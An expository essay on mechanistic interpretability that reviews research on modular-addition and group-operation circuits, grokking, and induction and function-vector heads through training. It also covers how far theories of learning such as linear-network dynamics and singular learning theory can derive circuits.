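When Morwani and colleagues trained networks that fitted their assumptions more closely, nearly every neuron used a single frequency. In a ReLU network with an ordinary penalty, a typical neuron had about 90 per cent of its strength in one frequency.

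Applied to Nanda's network, the theorem predicts the right kind of feature but the wrong number of frequencies. This doesn't refute the theorem, which wasn't about that network. Nor is it a reason to doubt the five frequencies, since researchers could count them in the weights. Even someone who wouldn't trust the circuit until a theory implied it would have needed the circuit to find out how far the theory applied.

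In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later explained much of the mismatch. Networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number do learn all the frequencies. If the network has another layer, or learns its own encoding of the numbers, it learns fewer frequencies, and their number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues proved that about this many frequencies, chosen at random, are enough for the right answer to score well above the others. But their proof assumes that the neurons compute waves, which they justified by examining trained networks.

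Morwani and colleagues describe where training would end if it found the best possible weights, but not how gradient descent gets there. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) still described the training dynamics behind these algorithms as much less well understood than the algorithms themselves. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) then gave a theory predicting how a two-layer network acquires its frequencies in steps, with groups of neurons sharing each one. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete inside each neuron, and the winner depends on their strength and alignment in the random starting weights. That would explain why the random seed decides which frequencies a network uses.

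These derivations depend on their assumptions. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with one neuron need not settle on a single frequency under several versions of gradient descent. One neuron is far below the width that Morwani's theorem requires, so the two results are compatible. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) proves that the encoded numbers must form a closed loop if the network has learned that the order and grouping of additions don't matter. Because the proof assumes that the network has already learned this, it is only partly a derivation from training. For Nanda's own network, inspecting the weights gives a more exact answer than any of these theories. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance.

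### What circuit efficiency predicted

Training theory was more useful for predicting what happens when training changes. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, suppose that a network can contain two families of circuits. One memorises the training pairs, and the other computes the answer for any pair. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

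in which the second term is weight decay, a charge for large weights. A circuit is efficient if it gives confident answers with small weights. Grokking happens when the general circuit is the more efficient of the two but takes longer to learn. Once it exists, the network can lower its loss by strengthening it and letting the memorised answers fade.

The general circuit needs the same weight norm however many training pairs there are, but memorising needs a larger norm with each extra pair. Suppose the general circuit needs 500 units and memorising needs one unit per pair. Weight decay then favours the general circuit when there are more than 500 pairs and memorising when there are fewer. Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size.

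This led them to predict that a network could lose an ability it had learned, which they called ungrokking. They trained a network on every pair, then continued training it on only some of them. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the omitted pairs collapsed from near perfect to near zero. As the theory implied, the collapse came at about the same dataset size regardless of the strength of weight decay. Forgetting usually involves training on something new, but here the researchers had only removed examples.

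Varma and colleagues also thought that a network trained on a dataset near the critical size might end up with a mixture of the two circuits and middling accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did this, including one that reached 83 per cent accuracy. This semi-grokking supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory also allowed for the network to end up with only one circuit. A larger gap is that the theory depends on weight decay, but other researchers have seen grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that some other feature of training has a similar effect.

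The theory explains why a circuit might not last. Just before ungrokking begins, the network could pass every test of the trigonometric algorithm. A developer who planned to continue training on a small dataset could learn of the risk from the theory, but not from those tests. But the theory itself drew on analysis of the finished circuit. Varma and colleagues used the earlier reverse engineering as evidence that a general circuit exists and to identify networks that had stopped memorising.

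### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues thought the network multiplied sines and cosines to add two angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) called this the clock algorithm and described a simpler one that some networks seemed to use instead.

The pizza algorithm averages the positions of the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 11 and 1 lies towards 12, as does the point halfway between 10 and 2. The point halfway between 5 and 7 lies towards 6, on the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 12, so the line gives the answer. Each possible answer has its own line, and the network has to find the line closest to the midpoint, like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. The algorithm is weak for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 3 and 9, because their midpoint is the centre, where all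 the lines meet.

The two algorithms give different scores at each frequency:

$$\text{clock: } \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right| \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

The extra factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. With modulus 7 and all three frequencies, the clock gives the right answer a score of 3 for both 4 + 4 and 3 + 5. The pizza also gives it a score of 3 for 4 + 4, but only about 1.75 for 3 + 5.

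Zhong and colleagues looked for this difference in two fully trained networks with a modulus of 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had to give both inputs the same attention, so it had no easy way to multiply. The scores depended strongly on the distance between the inputs in the network with fixed attention, and much less in the ordinary one. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. When they varied the strength of attention across many training runs, the networks switched fairly sharply between the two patterns.

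The network with fixed attention also contained three extra circles that seemed suited to the pairs the main circles handled badly. The main circles alone gave 99.7 per cent accuracy, and the extra ones alone gave 16.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues guessed that the extra circles had helped early in training, before weight decay weakened them, but did not check this against earlier checkpoints. If the guess is right, the extra circles are vestigial.

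Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed the distinction in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They analyzed the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, examining all the neurons with the same frequency as a group instead of one by one. If the ordinary network added angles, the signals entering these neurons should have formed a ring. Instead, they formed a filled disc, which is what averaging produces, and the disc was nearly identical in both networks. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that a pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

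If they are right, the best-known explanation in this part of the field had its middle step wrong for almost three years. The network still starts with circles and ends with cosines, but it doesn't get from one to the other by adding angles in the way described. The original ablations could not reveal this because they mostly tested which frequencies the network used. The progress measures could not reveal it either, because a network using the pizza algorithm would probably have passed through the same three phases.

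The networks may still differ. Zhong's measurements of the scores show a real difference in how much distance matters, and networks that share a disc at one stage can still differ later on. Whether they use "the same algorithm" also depends on how finely one distinguishes between algorithms. McCracken and colleagues count both as versions of a single method, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates and the network picks the one that all the groups share. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

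Neither side used checkpoints to argue its case. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did need many seeds, because "does not arise in practice" is a claim about what training produces. Zhong's runs show why such claims need many networks, since only about a third of their one-layer transformers met a strict test for having circular encodings at all. But for the two released networks, a better measurement of the same weights changed the diagnosis.

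### Two explanations of shuffling

A similar dispute arose over networks that combine shuffles. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways. Given two of these rearrangements, the network has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second. Mathematicians call a system of operations like this a group. Modular addition is also a group, but the order of the shuffles matters, while the order of the numbers in addition does not.

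Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each shuffle $a$ into a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one shuffle after the other. Such a set of matrices is called a representation. The score of an answer $c$ is then

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the shuffle that undoes $c$, and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The sum is largest when $c$ is right, because undoing the correct answer returns every card to its place. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the formula gives twice the cosine from before.

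The evidence looked good, since two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores and removing the rest did not affect the loss. Chughtai and colleagues also followed the network through training and saw it learn one representation around epoch 250 and the other around epoch 50,000. Networks trained from other seeds learned different representations. The team took this as evidence that studying one network is not enough to predict in detail what others will do.

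In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network on the same task and argued instead that it works with cosets. These are certain equal-sized sets of shuffles, such as the 24 that move the top card to third place.

Theory did not settle which explanation was right. Morwani and colleagues had already extended their margin argument to groups, including this one, and proved that each neuron in the best network uses a single representation. That matched what Chughtai and colleagues had seen, but it did not show how the network uses those representations. As with addition, the theorem also predicted that every representation except a trivial one would appear, whereas the main network used two out of six. The times at which the representations appeared in training also seem compatible with both explanations.

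Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) re-examined the weights in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* and found structure that both teams had missed. The network's matrices rearrange a small set of points. For shuffles of four cards, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and for five cards, they are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The shuffles that move one corner to another form a coset, so each team had described part of the same structure.

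Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations with the kind of accuracy proof that Jason Gross and colleagues had used on networks that find the largest number. They built an idealised network from each explanation. For each pair of shuffles, they checked whether the right answer's lead in the idealised network was larger than any possible difference between that network's scores and the real network's.

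The new explanation gave a guarantee of at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, in a third of the time it takes to try every input. Wu and colleagues could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The proofs therefore revealed a gap in those explanations that variance scores and ablations had not, although they did not verify the new explanation for every network. Where the guarantee was weak, the network may work differently, or the method may have allowed for larger errors than the network makes. More analysis of those networks' weights could show which is true.

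## Do circuits in language models stay the same through training?

Developers often keep training a language model after researchers have described a circuit in it, whereas networks that add numbers or combine shuffles learn a single task and nobody trains them further once they have learned it. How long a description of a language model's circuit stays true is partly an empirical question. The best evidence concerns induction heads, which Biderman and colleagues consider arguably the most studied mechanism in language models.

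### How an induction head works

Suppose a model has read "Petra Novak sang. Petra", with each word and the full stop as one token. "Novak" is a good guess for the next token, and the model can make that guess with two attention heads, one in an earlier layer than the other.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Petra | Novak | sang | . | Petra |
| Added by the earlier head | – | follows "Petra" | follows "Novak" | follows "sang" | follows "." |

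The earlier head, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies information from it. Position 2 now carries the information that it follows "Petra". In the later layer, the induction head at position 5 forms a query that matches the key of any position following "Petra", so it attends to position 2 and raises the score of "Novak".

The same steps would work for any pair of tokens, including meaningless ones. An ordinary transformer needs two layers to carry them out, because the later head's keys depend on the earlier head's output.

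Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour. When a random sequence of tokens is repeated, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it. Different mechanisms could fit this definition. In GPT-2, the researchers saw signs of another mechanism, in which an earlier head passes on the position of the current token's previous occurrence and the induction head attends to the position after it.

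### The evidence from 2022

Language models predict a text better as they read more of it, although their weights don't change. Olsson and colleagues called this in-context learning and measured it by comparing the average loss on the 50th token of a text with the loss on the 500th:

$$L_{50} - L_{500}$$

This reverses their subtraction, so a higher score means more in-context learning. At a score of 0.4, the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 ($e^{0.4}$) times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

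"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. It scored in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this score jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models never formed induction heads or learned much from context.

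The researchers then changed the architecture so that each key mixed in the key from the position before:

$$\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the ordinary key at position $j$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that training adjusts for each head. The key for "Novak" now contains some of the key for "Petra", so one head can perform the whole task. With this change, one-layer models did learn from context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. This change was an intervention on training, like suppressing grammatical attention heads in BERT.

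| Evidence | Where it came from | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Checkpoints | All sizes |
| Changing the keys shifts when in-context learning appears | New training runs | Clearest in small models |
| Removing induction heads removes in-context learning | Ablation | Small models only |
| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Examples from trained models | Large models |
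| The weights carry out the copying rule | Reading the weights | Small models without MLP blocks |

Olsson and colleagues called their ablations "by far our strongest evidence" where they had them. In small models without MLP blocks, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning, from the jump to the end of training. For large models, their evidence was mainly about timing. They cautioned that the jump might mark the point at which a model first learns to combine layers, which would let induction heads and other mechanisms form together. They also warned that the mechanism could change after the jump even if the score stayed steady, so their claim was more secure for the jump than for the end of training.

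### Function-vector heads

In-context learning also commonly means doing a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", a model should continue with "dry". Literal copying doesn't help, because "wet" hasn't appeared before. Other researchers had found heads, called function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task itself, here something like "give the opposite". To identify them, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, insert the average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.

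*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more. Removing induction heads also reduced it, but heads that score highly as one kind tend to score fairly highly as the other. With the strongest function-vector heads left in place, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters did about as much harm as removing random heads. In the smallest model, removing either kind had similar effects.

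On the loss-based score, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap was smaller in larger models. The 2022 result therefore partly holds for that score, but it was a mistake to assume that it also explained few-shot tasks.

Ablating heads in finished models was enough to show which ones matter for few-shot tasks, provided the researcher chose the right measure and allowed for the overlap. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, about when few-shot accuracy began to rise, and function-vector heads appeared only around step 16,000. Induction heads may well have driven the early rise, but it would have been wrong to conclude from this timing that they account for the final model's few-shot ability.

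Yin and Steinhardt traced where the function-vector heads came from, which ablation could not have shown, by examining eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Many of these heads had started out with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from function-vector to induction. Yin and Steinhardt favor the explanation that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism, though some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores fall because their attention is more divided. That explanation fits poorly with the damage done by removing function-vector heads that show little induction. As future work, they suggest removing induction heads during training, which would test the stepping-stone idea directly.

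Biderman and colleagues present induction heads as a success for the study of training. They cite this work as showing that models rely less on induction heads as they memorise each task in their weights. But a function-vector head still gets the task from the prompt, so the work doesn't quite show this. Memorisation does displace in-context learning in some small networks, however.

### An ability that came and went

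In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained networks to label a handwritten character after seeing eight labelled ones. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, and some of the eight were always the same kind as the ninth. A network could therefore succeed by copying the label from the sequence or by memorising the label for each kind of character.

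To tell these apart, the researchers replaced the labels with 0 and 1 at random, which made memorised labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose and then, with much longer training, fell, even as the training loss kept improving. An earlier study used the same settings but stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, and did not see the decline. Penalising large weights seemed to prevent the decline, at least for as long as the researchers trained. They took this to mean that copying needs smaller weights than memorising, much as the general circuit for modular addition does.

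None of these experiments used a large language model, and the researchers suggest that some properties of ordinary text, such as its many rare words, may delay the effect. The results are a reason to test for the ability again after further training, but they are weak grounds for predicting that any particular chatbot will lose it.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) identifies what changes inside a two-layer network on a shorter version of the task, in which the network sees two labelled characters and must label a third. Late in training, the network still used the labels in the sequence, but only as a list of options. It chose the label it had memorised for the third character, regardless of which character that label stood beside. When the researchers swapped the two labels, the network at its in-context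 peak changed its answer to match the sequence, while the late network kept giving the memorised label.

The researchers then moved weights between checkpoints. Giving every checkpoint the final layer 2 weights made little difference to behaviour after the initial jump. Fixing layer 1 at a given checkpoint stopped behaviour from changing after that point. The switch therefore came from layer 1, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one. The induction heads in layer 2 stayed almost the same but were now part of a different strategy.

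An experimenter with only the final network could have discovered its strategy by swapping the labels. But she would have been puzzled that the strategy depends on layer 1, since a one-layer network can learn it. Blocking layer 1's influence on the keys in layer 2 cut accuracy from 98.7 to 57.5 per cent, when guessing gives 50. The training history suggests that this dependence came from an earlier strategy, copying from context, which uses the same parts of layer 2 and had already made them depend on layer 1.

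Sometimes a connection becomes unnecessary during training. In a similar small network, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that cutting the direct route from layer 1 to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points at the end of training, although the same route had helped to reduce the loss at earlier checkpoints.

### The same algorithm in different heads

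In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in language models trained on ordinary text. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spanning 300 billion tokens of training. One of their four tasks was choosing between "Mary" and "John".

In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Pythia processes 2.1 million tokens per step, so labelling this head a name mover would have been right at step 10,000 but wrong by step 15,000. The model's performance held steady because other heads took over.

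Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm the model used at the end of training, then checked whether the same kinds of head had carried it out earlier. For instance, they measured what share of the earlier layers' total effect on the name movers came from the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. Such shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that write the answer. They stayed stable once all the parts had formed, and were also high in the larger models.

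This is good evidence that the algorithm persisted. But the measurements tested for the algorithm found in the final model, so they could have missed another method that contributed at some checkpoints. The circuits also differed between models. The larger models' circuits used heads that detect duplicate names, but the 160-million-parameter model's circuit did not. Heads that suppress words already in the text worked against the right answer in GPT-2, but helped in Pythia by suppressing the wrong name.

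Whether a circuit counts as "the same" depends on what one compares. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes a component's function, its position, when it develops, its relations to other components, and its location in the space of possible weights. The name-choosing circuit kept its functions and relations while its positions changed. Trott also compared heads that attend to the preceding token across nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. These heads emerged around step 1,000 in nearly every run, and somewhat earlier in larger models, but their layer varied considerably more than their timing. Trott notes that attention alone doesn't establish what a head does. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 6 in one seed to match head 6 in another.

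### Matching features between checkpoints

Within one training run, an attention head keeps the same layer and number, so a researcher can test what head 6 of layer 4 does at every checkpoint. Features are harder to follow because they are directions that a method such as a sparse autoencoder has to find. Training a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint produces separate dictionaries whose entries aren't matched to one another. Biderman and colleagues note that autoencoders with different random starting points can learn different features even from the same model, so when a feature seems to vanish between checkpoints, the autoencoder may have failed to find it.

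Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, dealt with this by training one dictionary on many checkpoints at once. The method, called a crosscoder, approximates the activations $\mathbf{x}^{(t)}$ at checkpoint $t$ as

$$\mathbf{x}^{(t)} \approx \sum_j z_j\, \mathbf{d}_j^{(t)}$$

leaving out a constant term. For a given input, each feature has one strength $z_j$ shared by all checkpoints, but its direction $\mathbf{d}_j^{(t)}$ can differ. Where a feature doesn't exist, training shrinks its direction almost to zero, so the length of the direction shows when the feature appears and how strong it is.

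Ge and colleagues applied this method to the middle layers of two Pythia models, using 32 of the 154 available checkpoints. Some features existed in the random starting network and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and lasted for over 60 per cent of the checkpoints. Feature directions before and after that step were nearly at right angles, so matching features by direction would have failed for many of them.

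Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. That order makes sense, since induction depends on previous-token information. But Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads at around step 1,000. The two results need not conflict, because Yin and Steinhardt measured attention on repeated random tokens, while the other result measures features in a single layer on ordinary text. The step at which induction appears therefore depends on which of these is measured.

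Here too, the model kept an ability while the features behind it changed. After phrases such as "The teachers near the desk", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Three different features were the largest contributor to this preference at different points in training. One marked phrases like "near the desk", and the other two marked where such phrases end. Across the tasks and checkpoints the researchers tested, removing a few tens of features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few tens recovered it.

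A crosscoder solves the matching problem partly by assuming that a feature responds to the same inputs at every checkpoint, since $z_j$ is shared. If a feature for plural nouns gradually narrowed to plural subjects, the crosscoder would have to represent it as two features, one fading as the other grew. The computation required also rises in proportion to the number of checkpoints, which limits how finely a change can be tracked. Tigges and colleagues complain that few model families offer checkpoints across many sizes, which is why so much of this evidence comes from Pythia.

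### How far a circuit claim extends

Tests at one checkpoint support a claim about that checkpoint. The Pythia results make it reasonable to expect a simple algorithm to survive more training of the same kind, but much less reasonable to expect the same heads to carry it out.

Fine-tuning is a larger change, because it alters the data and often the loss. Tigges and colleagues did not study fine-tuning, and they expect that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, could behave differently. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes research on models that learn new facts through continued training. The circuits for those facts change structure rapidly at first and then stabilize. This suggests waiting until a circuit has stabilized before describing it, but it provides little evidence about what happens to the circuits a model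 already had.

Extending a claim to a model of another size carries a similar risk. The name-choosing algorithm carried over from 160 million parameters to 2.8 billion with small differences, but induction heads were important for few-shot tasks only in the smallest model, not the largest. Olsson and colleagues had argued that a change in the mechanism with size should show up in their measurements. Their score was poorly suited to detecting this change, because it hardly depends on the heads that matter most for few-shot tasks.

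A developer who has fine-tuned a model can repeat the original tests on the new weights, using the old circuit as a guide. She doesn't need the checkpoints in between, though they would help her judge how often to repeat the tests. She should retest the old heads and also search for other heads that do the same job. A monitor attached only to head 6 of layer 4 would have stopped working after 30 billion tokens, even though the model still chose the right names.

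## How much of a circuit can be derived from a theory of learning?

The derivation requirement would be a poor standard if nobody could meet it. Researchers can calculate the whole course of training for a few very simple kinds of network, and they have partial theories of more realistic ones. So far, these theories predict what a network will learn, and in what order, much better than they predict which of its parts will carry out the learned computation.

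### A network with an exact solution

In a linear network, each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights. It lacks steps such as setting negative values to zero, which let ordinary networks compute more complicated things. With two layers, the output for an input $x$ is

$$\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$$

A single table equal to $W_2 W_1$ would give the same output as the two layers, so the second layer doesn't let the network compute anything new. But it changes how the network learns, because the effect of adjusting a weight in one layer now depends on the weights in the other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the resulting learning equations in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

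In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli later applied the solution to a network that learns facts about living things. The network receives an item, such as a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose, and has to output its properties, such as being able to move or having petals. The data contain several patterns, called modes, each linking a set of items to the properties that go with them. One mode separates animals from plants, and a weaker one separates birds from fish. The strength $s$ of a mode measures how much of the data it explains.

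Let $a$ be the strength that the network has given a mode so far. Training changes it according to

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a)$$

where $\tau$ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because $a$ is small. It then speeds up, and slows again as $a$ approaches $s$. Starting from $a_0$, the mode reaches half its full strength at

$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s} \ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)$$

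Suppose the mode for animals and plants has strength 2, the mode for birds and fish has strength 1, and both start at 0.001. The first reaches half its full strength at about $1.9\tau$ and the second at about $3.5\tau$. The table shows the share of its full strength each mode has reached.

| Time | Animals and plants ($s = 2$) | Birds and fish ($s = 1$) | Either mode, with only one layer of weights |
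|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau$ | 3% | 1% | 63% |
| $2\tau$ | 60% | 5% | 86% |
| $3\tau$ | 99% | 29% | 95% |
| $4\tau$ | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| $5\tau$ | 100% | 96% | 99% |

With one layer of weights, every mode reaches half its final value at about $0.69\tau$, whatever its strength. The second layer therefore makes the network learn stronger modes first and improve fairly suddenly on each. This is a derivation because it starts from the architecture, data, loss and update rule and ends with a curve that anyone can check.

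The solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the starting weights are small and arranged so that the modes don't interfere. In simulations, networks with ordinary small random weights followed the curves reasonably well, and so did a non-linear network on the same task. Saxe and colleagues warned that the non-linear network's match probably depends on the problem. No linear network can compute XOR, for example. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the approach to networks that set negative values to zero, by calculating how linear modules within them learn.

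A further gap, which matters more for circuits, is that the solution fixes the product $W_2 W_1$ but not the two tables individually. Rotating the activations between them by any angle, and undoing the rotation in the second table, leaves the output unchanged. In one network, the first neuron might distinguish animals from plants and the second birds from fish. After a 45-degree rotation, both neurons would carry a mixture of the two distinctions. The original and rotated networks give identical answers throughout training, but ablating the first neuron would remove one distinction in the original and damage both in the rotated network. The theory cannot predict which result a researcher will get.

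Theorists have also begun to solve simple models of attention. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies heads that learn from a signal with two parts, one that always points the same way and one that sometimes reverses. Two heads become more alike when the constant part is stronger, and more different when the reversing part is stronger. This helps explain why heads specialise, but if the heads start out interchangeable, which head takes which role must depend on chance.

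### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues consider linear networks one of five lines of evidence that a general theory of deep learning is emerging. They compare each line of evidence with a method or finding from physics.

| Line of evidence | Example in deep learning | Similar case in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable settings | Linear networks | The hydrogen atom |
| Simplifying limits | Networks with infinitely wide layers | A gas with infinitely many molecules |
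| Simple empirical laws | Loss falls predictably as models and datasets grow | Kepler's laws |
| Theories of training settings | A rule for adjusting the learning rate to a network's width | Rewriting equations so that units drop out |
| Universal behaviour | Different image generators turn the same noise into almost the same picture | Different materials behaving alike near a critical point |

Some of this work addresses whether a network has learned features at all. In one kind of infinitely wide network, training changes the output but barely changes the internal activations. In another, which scales down the final layer more, the activations adapt to the data. Finite networks show the same contrast. A circuit built from learned features could form only in the second kind, so a theorist can sometimes tell from the training setup whether one is worth looking for.

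Most of the evidence, however, concerns quantities that describe a whole network, such as its loss. This focus is deliberate, because Simon and colleagues think a theory that follows individual weights in a practical system "seems all but hopeless", and they compare it to a map as large as the world. They propose studying deep learning at three levels: learning mechanics as its physics, interpretability as its biology, and a psychology of models that covers their capabilities, personality and goals.

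Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of learning will support circuit research by testing its assumptions. Circuit researchers often assume that features are directions in activation space (linearity), that particular components carry out particular computations (locality), and that each feature matters for only a few inputs (sparsity). A theory might derive these properties from the data and the training process, or show when they fail. If it showed that networks store some kinds of information along curves, researchers would know not to look for that information with a method that finds only straight directions. But Simon and colleagues also list the definition of a feature among their open problems, and nobody can derive a circuit made of features until that definition is settled. They expect that explaining large language models will be "a heavy lift", and in the near term they hope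 for local theories of particular pieces.

*Quick Paper Review*, a response on the forum LessWrong, objects that even a successful learning mechanics would not identify the algorithm any particular network has learned, "let alone serve as a rigorous tool for auditing". It also finds the practical results limited, because theorists have mostly explained things that others had already observed. The main exception is the rule for adjusting the learning rate, which lets developers tune a small model and reuse the setting on a large one. The review says that even that rule follows from toy models or from experiment.

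One commenter replied that sophisticated theories of training have had so little success with large models that the missing complexity probably lies in the data. The commenter drew a comparison with physics, where almost any collection of molecules will behave like a gas under the right conditions, but the force that breaks a piece of metal can depend on flaws in that particular piece. Theorists can try to find out which properties of networks are similarly general and which depend on the details of a particular network.

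The reviewer doubted that the data explains theory's failures, arguing that the learning process must matter too, since a rock learns nothing however much data it gets. The problem was also already known. Experiments in 2016 had shown that networks can memorise random labels, so no theory could explain generalisation without considering what the network was learning. The reviewer also argued that simple toy models had been more useful than elaborate mathematics, because they led to sparse autoencoders, which at least one leading AI company uses in production.

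A few days later, the same reviewer published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. After further reading, they had come to see research on infinitely wide networks as a coherent tradition with confirmed predictions. They still considered a theory of which features a network learns "far from established".

The objection about auditing seems right, but it counts against requiring that circuits be derived from theory more than against learning mechanics. Simon and colleagues leave the algorithms of particular networks to interpretability, so anyone who won't trust a circuit until it is derived from learning mechanics is waiting for something the theory's advocates don't plan to provide.

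### Counting the changes that don't matter

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded, comes closer to the structure inside a network. It starts from the fact that one can often change a network's weights in many ways without changing its loss. The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures how precisely the weights have to be set. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $t$ of the present loss. Then

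$$\lambda = -\log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}$$

as $t$ shrinks to zero. Three imaginary networks with two weights each show how this works.

| Loss near its lowest point | Volume left when $t$ halves | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 50% | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ | 71% | 0.5 |
| $w_1^4$ | 84% | 0.25 |

Both weights matter in the first network. In the second, $w_2$ can take any value, and in the third, even $w_1$ can vary somewhat. A lower $\lambda$ means a simpler solution in this sense, although all three networks have the same number of weights.

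The theory describes Bayesian learning, in which a learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and revises them all as examples arrive. After $n$ examples, most of the probability lies in the region of weights with the lowest value of roughly

$$nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where $L$ is the loss in that region. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.07 and a $\lambda$ of 7, while region B has a loss of 0.05 and a $\lambda$ of 8.5. With 100 examples, A scores 39.2 and B scores 44.1, so the simpler region wins. With 1,000 examples, A scores 118.4 and B scores 108.7, so the more accurate one wins. The two are level at about 460 examples, and most of the probability moves from one to the other fairly abruptly around that point. Watanabe's theory treats such a shift as a phase transition.

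These figures are close to those of a real case. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a small network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. The network represents inputs as directions pointing to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon, which leaves one input out, is simpler but less accurate than a hexagon. Chen and colleagues calculated $\lambda$ for these shapes and confirmed that the Bayesian probabilities shift between them as the theory predicts. They then trained the network by gradient descent. The loss fell in steps, and the estimated $\lambda$ rose with each one. They suggested that a Bayesian phase transition underlies every such step.

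In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) conjectured more broadly that most of the sudden changes researchers report during training are phase transitions in Watanabe's sense. They proposed to understand a trained network by studying these transitions one at a time, much as a biologist studies an embryo. They admitted that this could fail if most structure forms gradually, or if transitions are too common to sort through.

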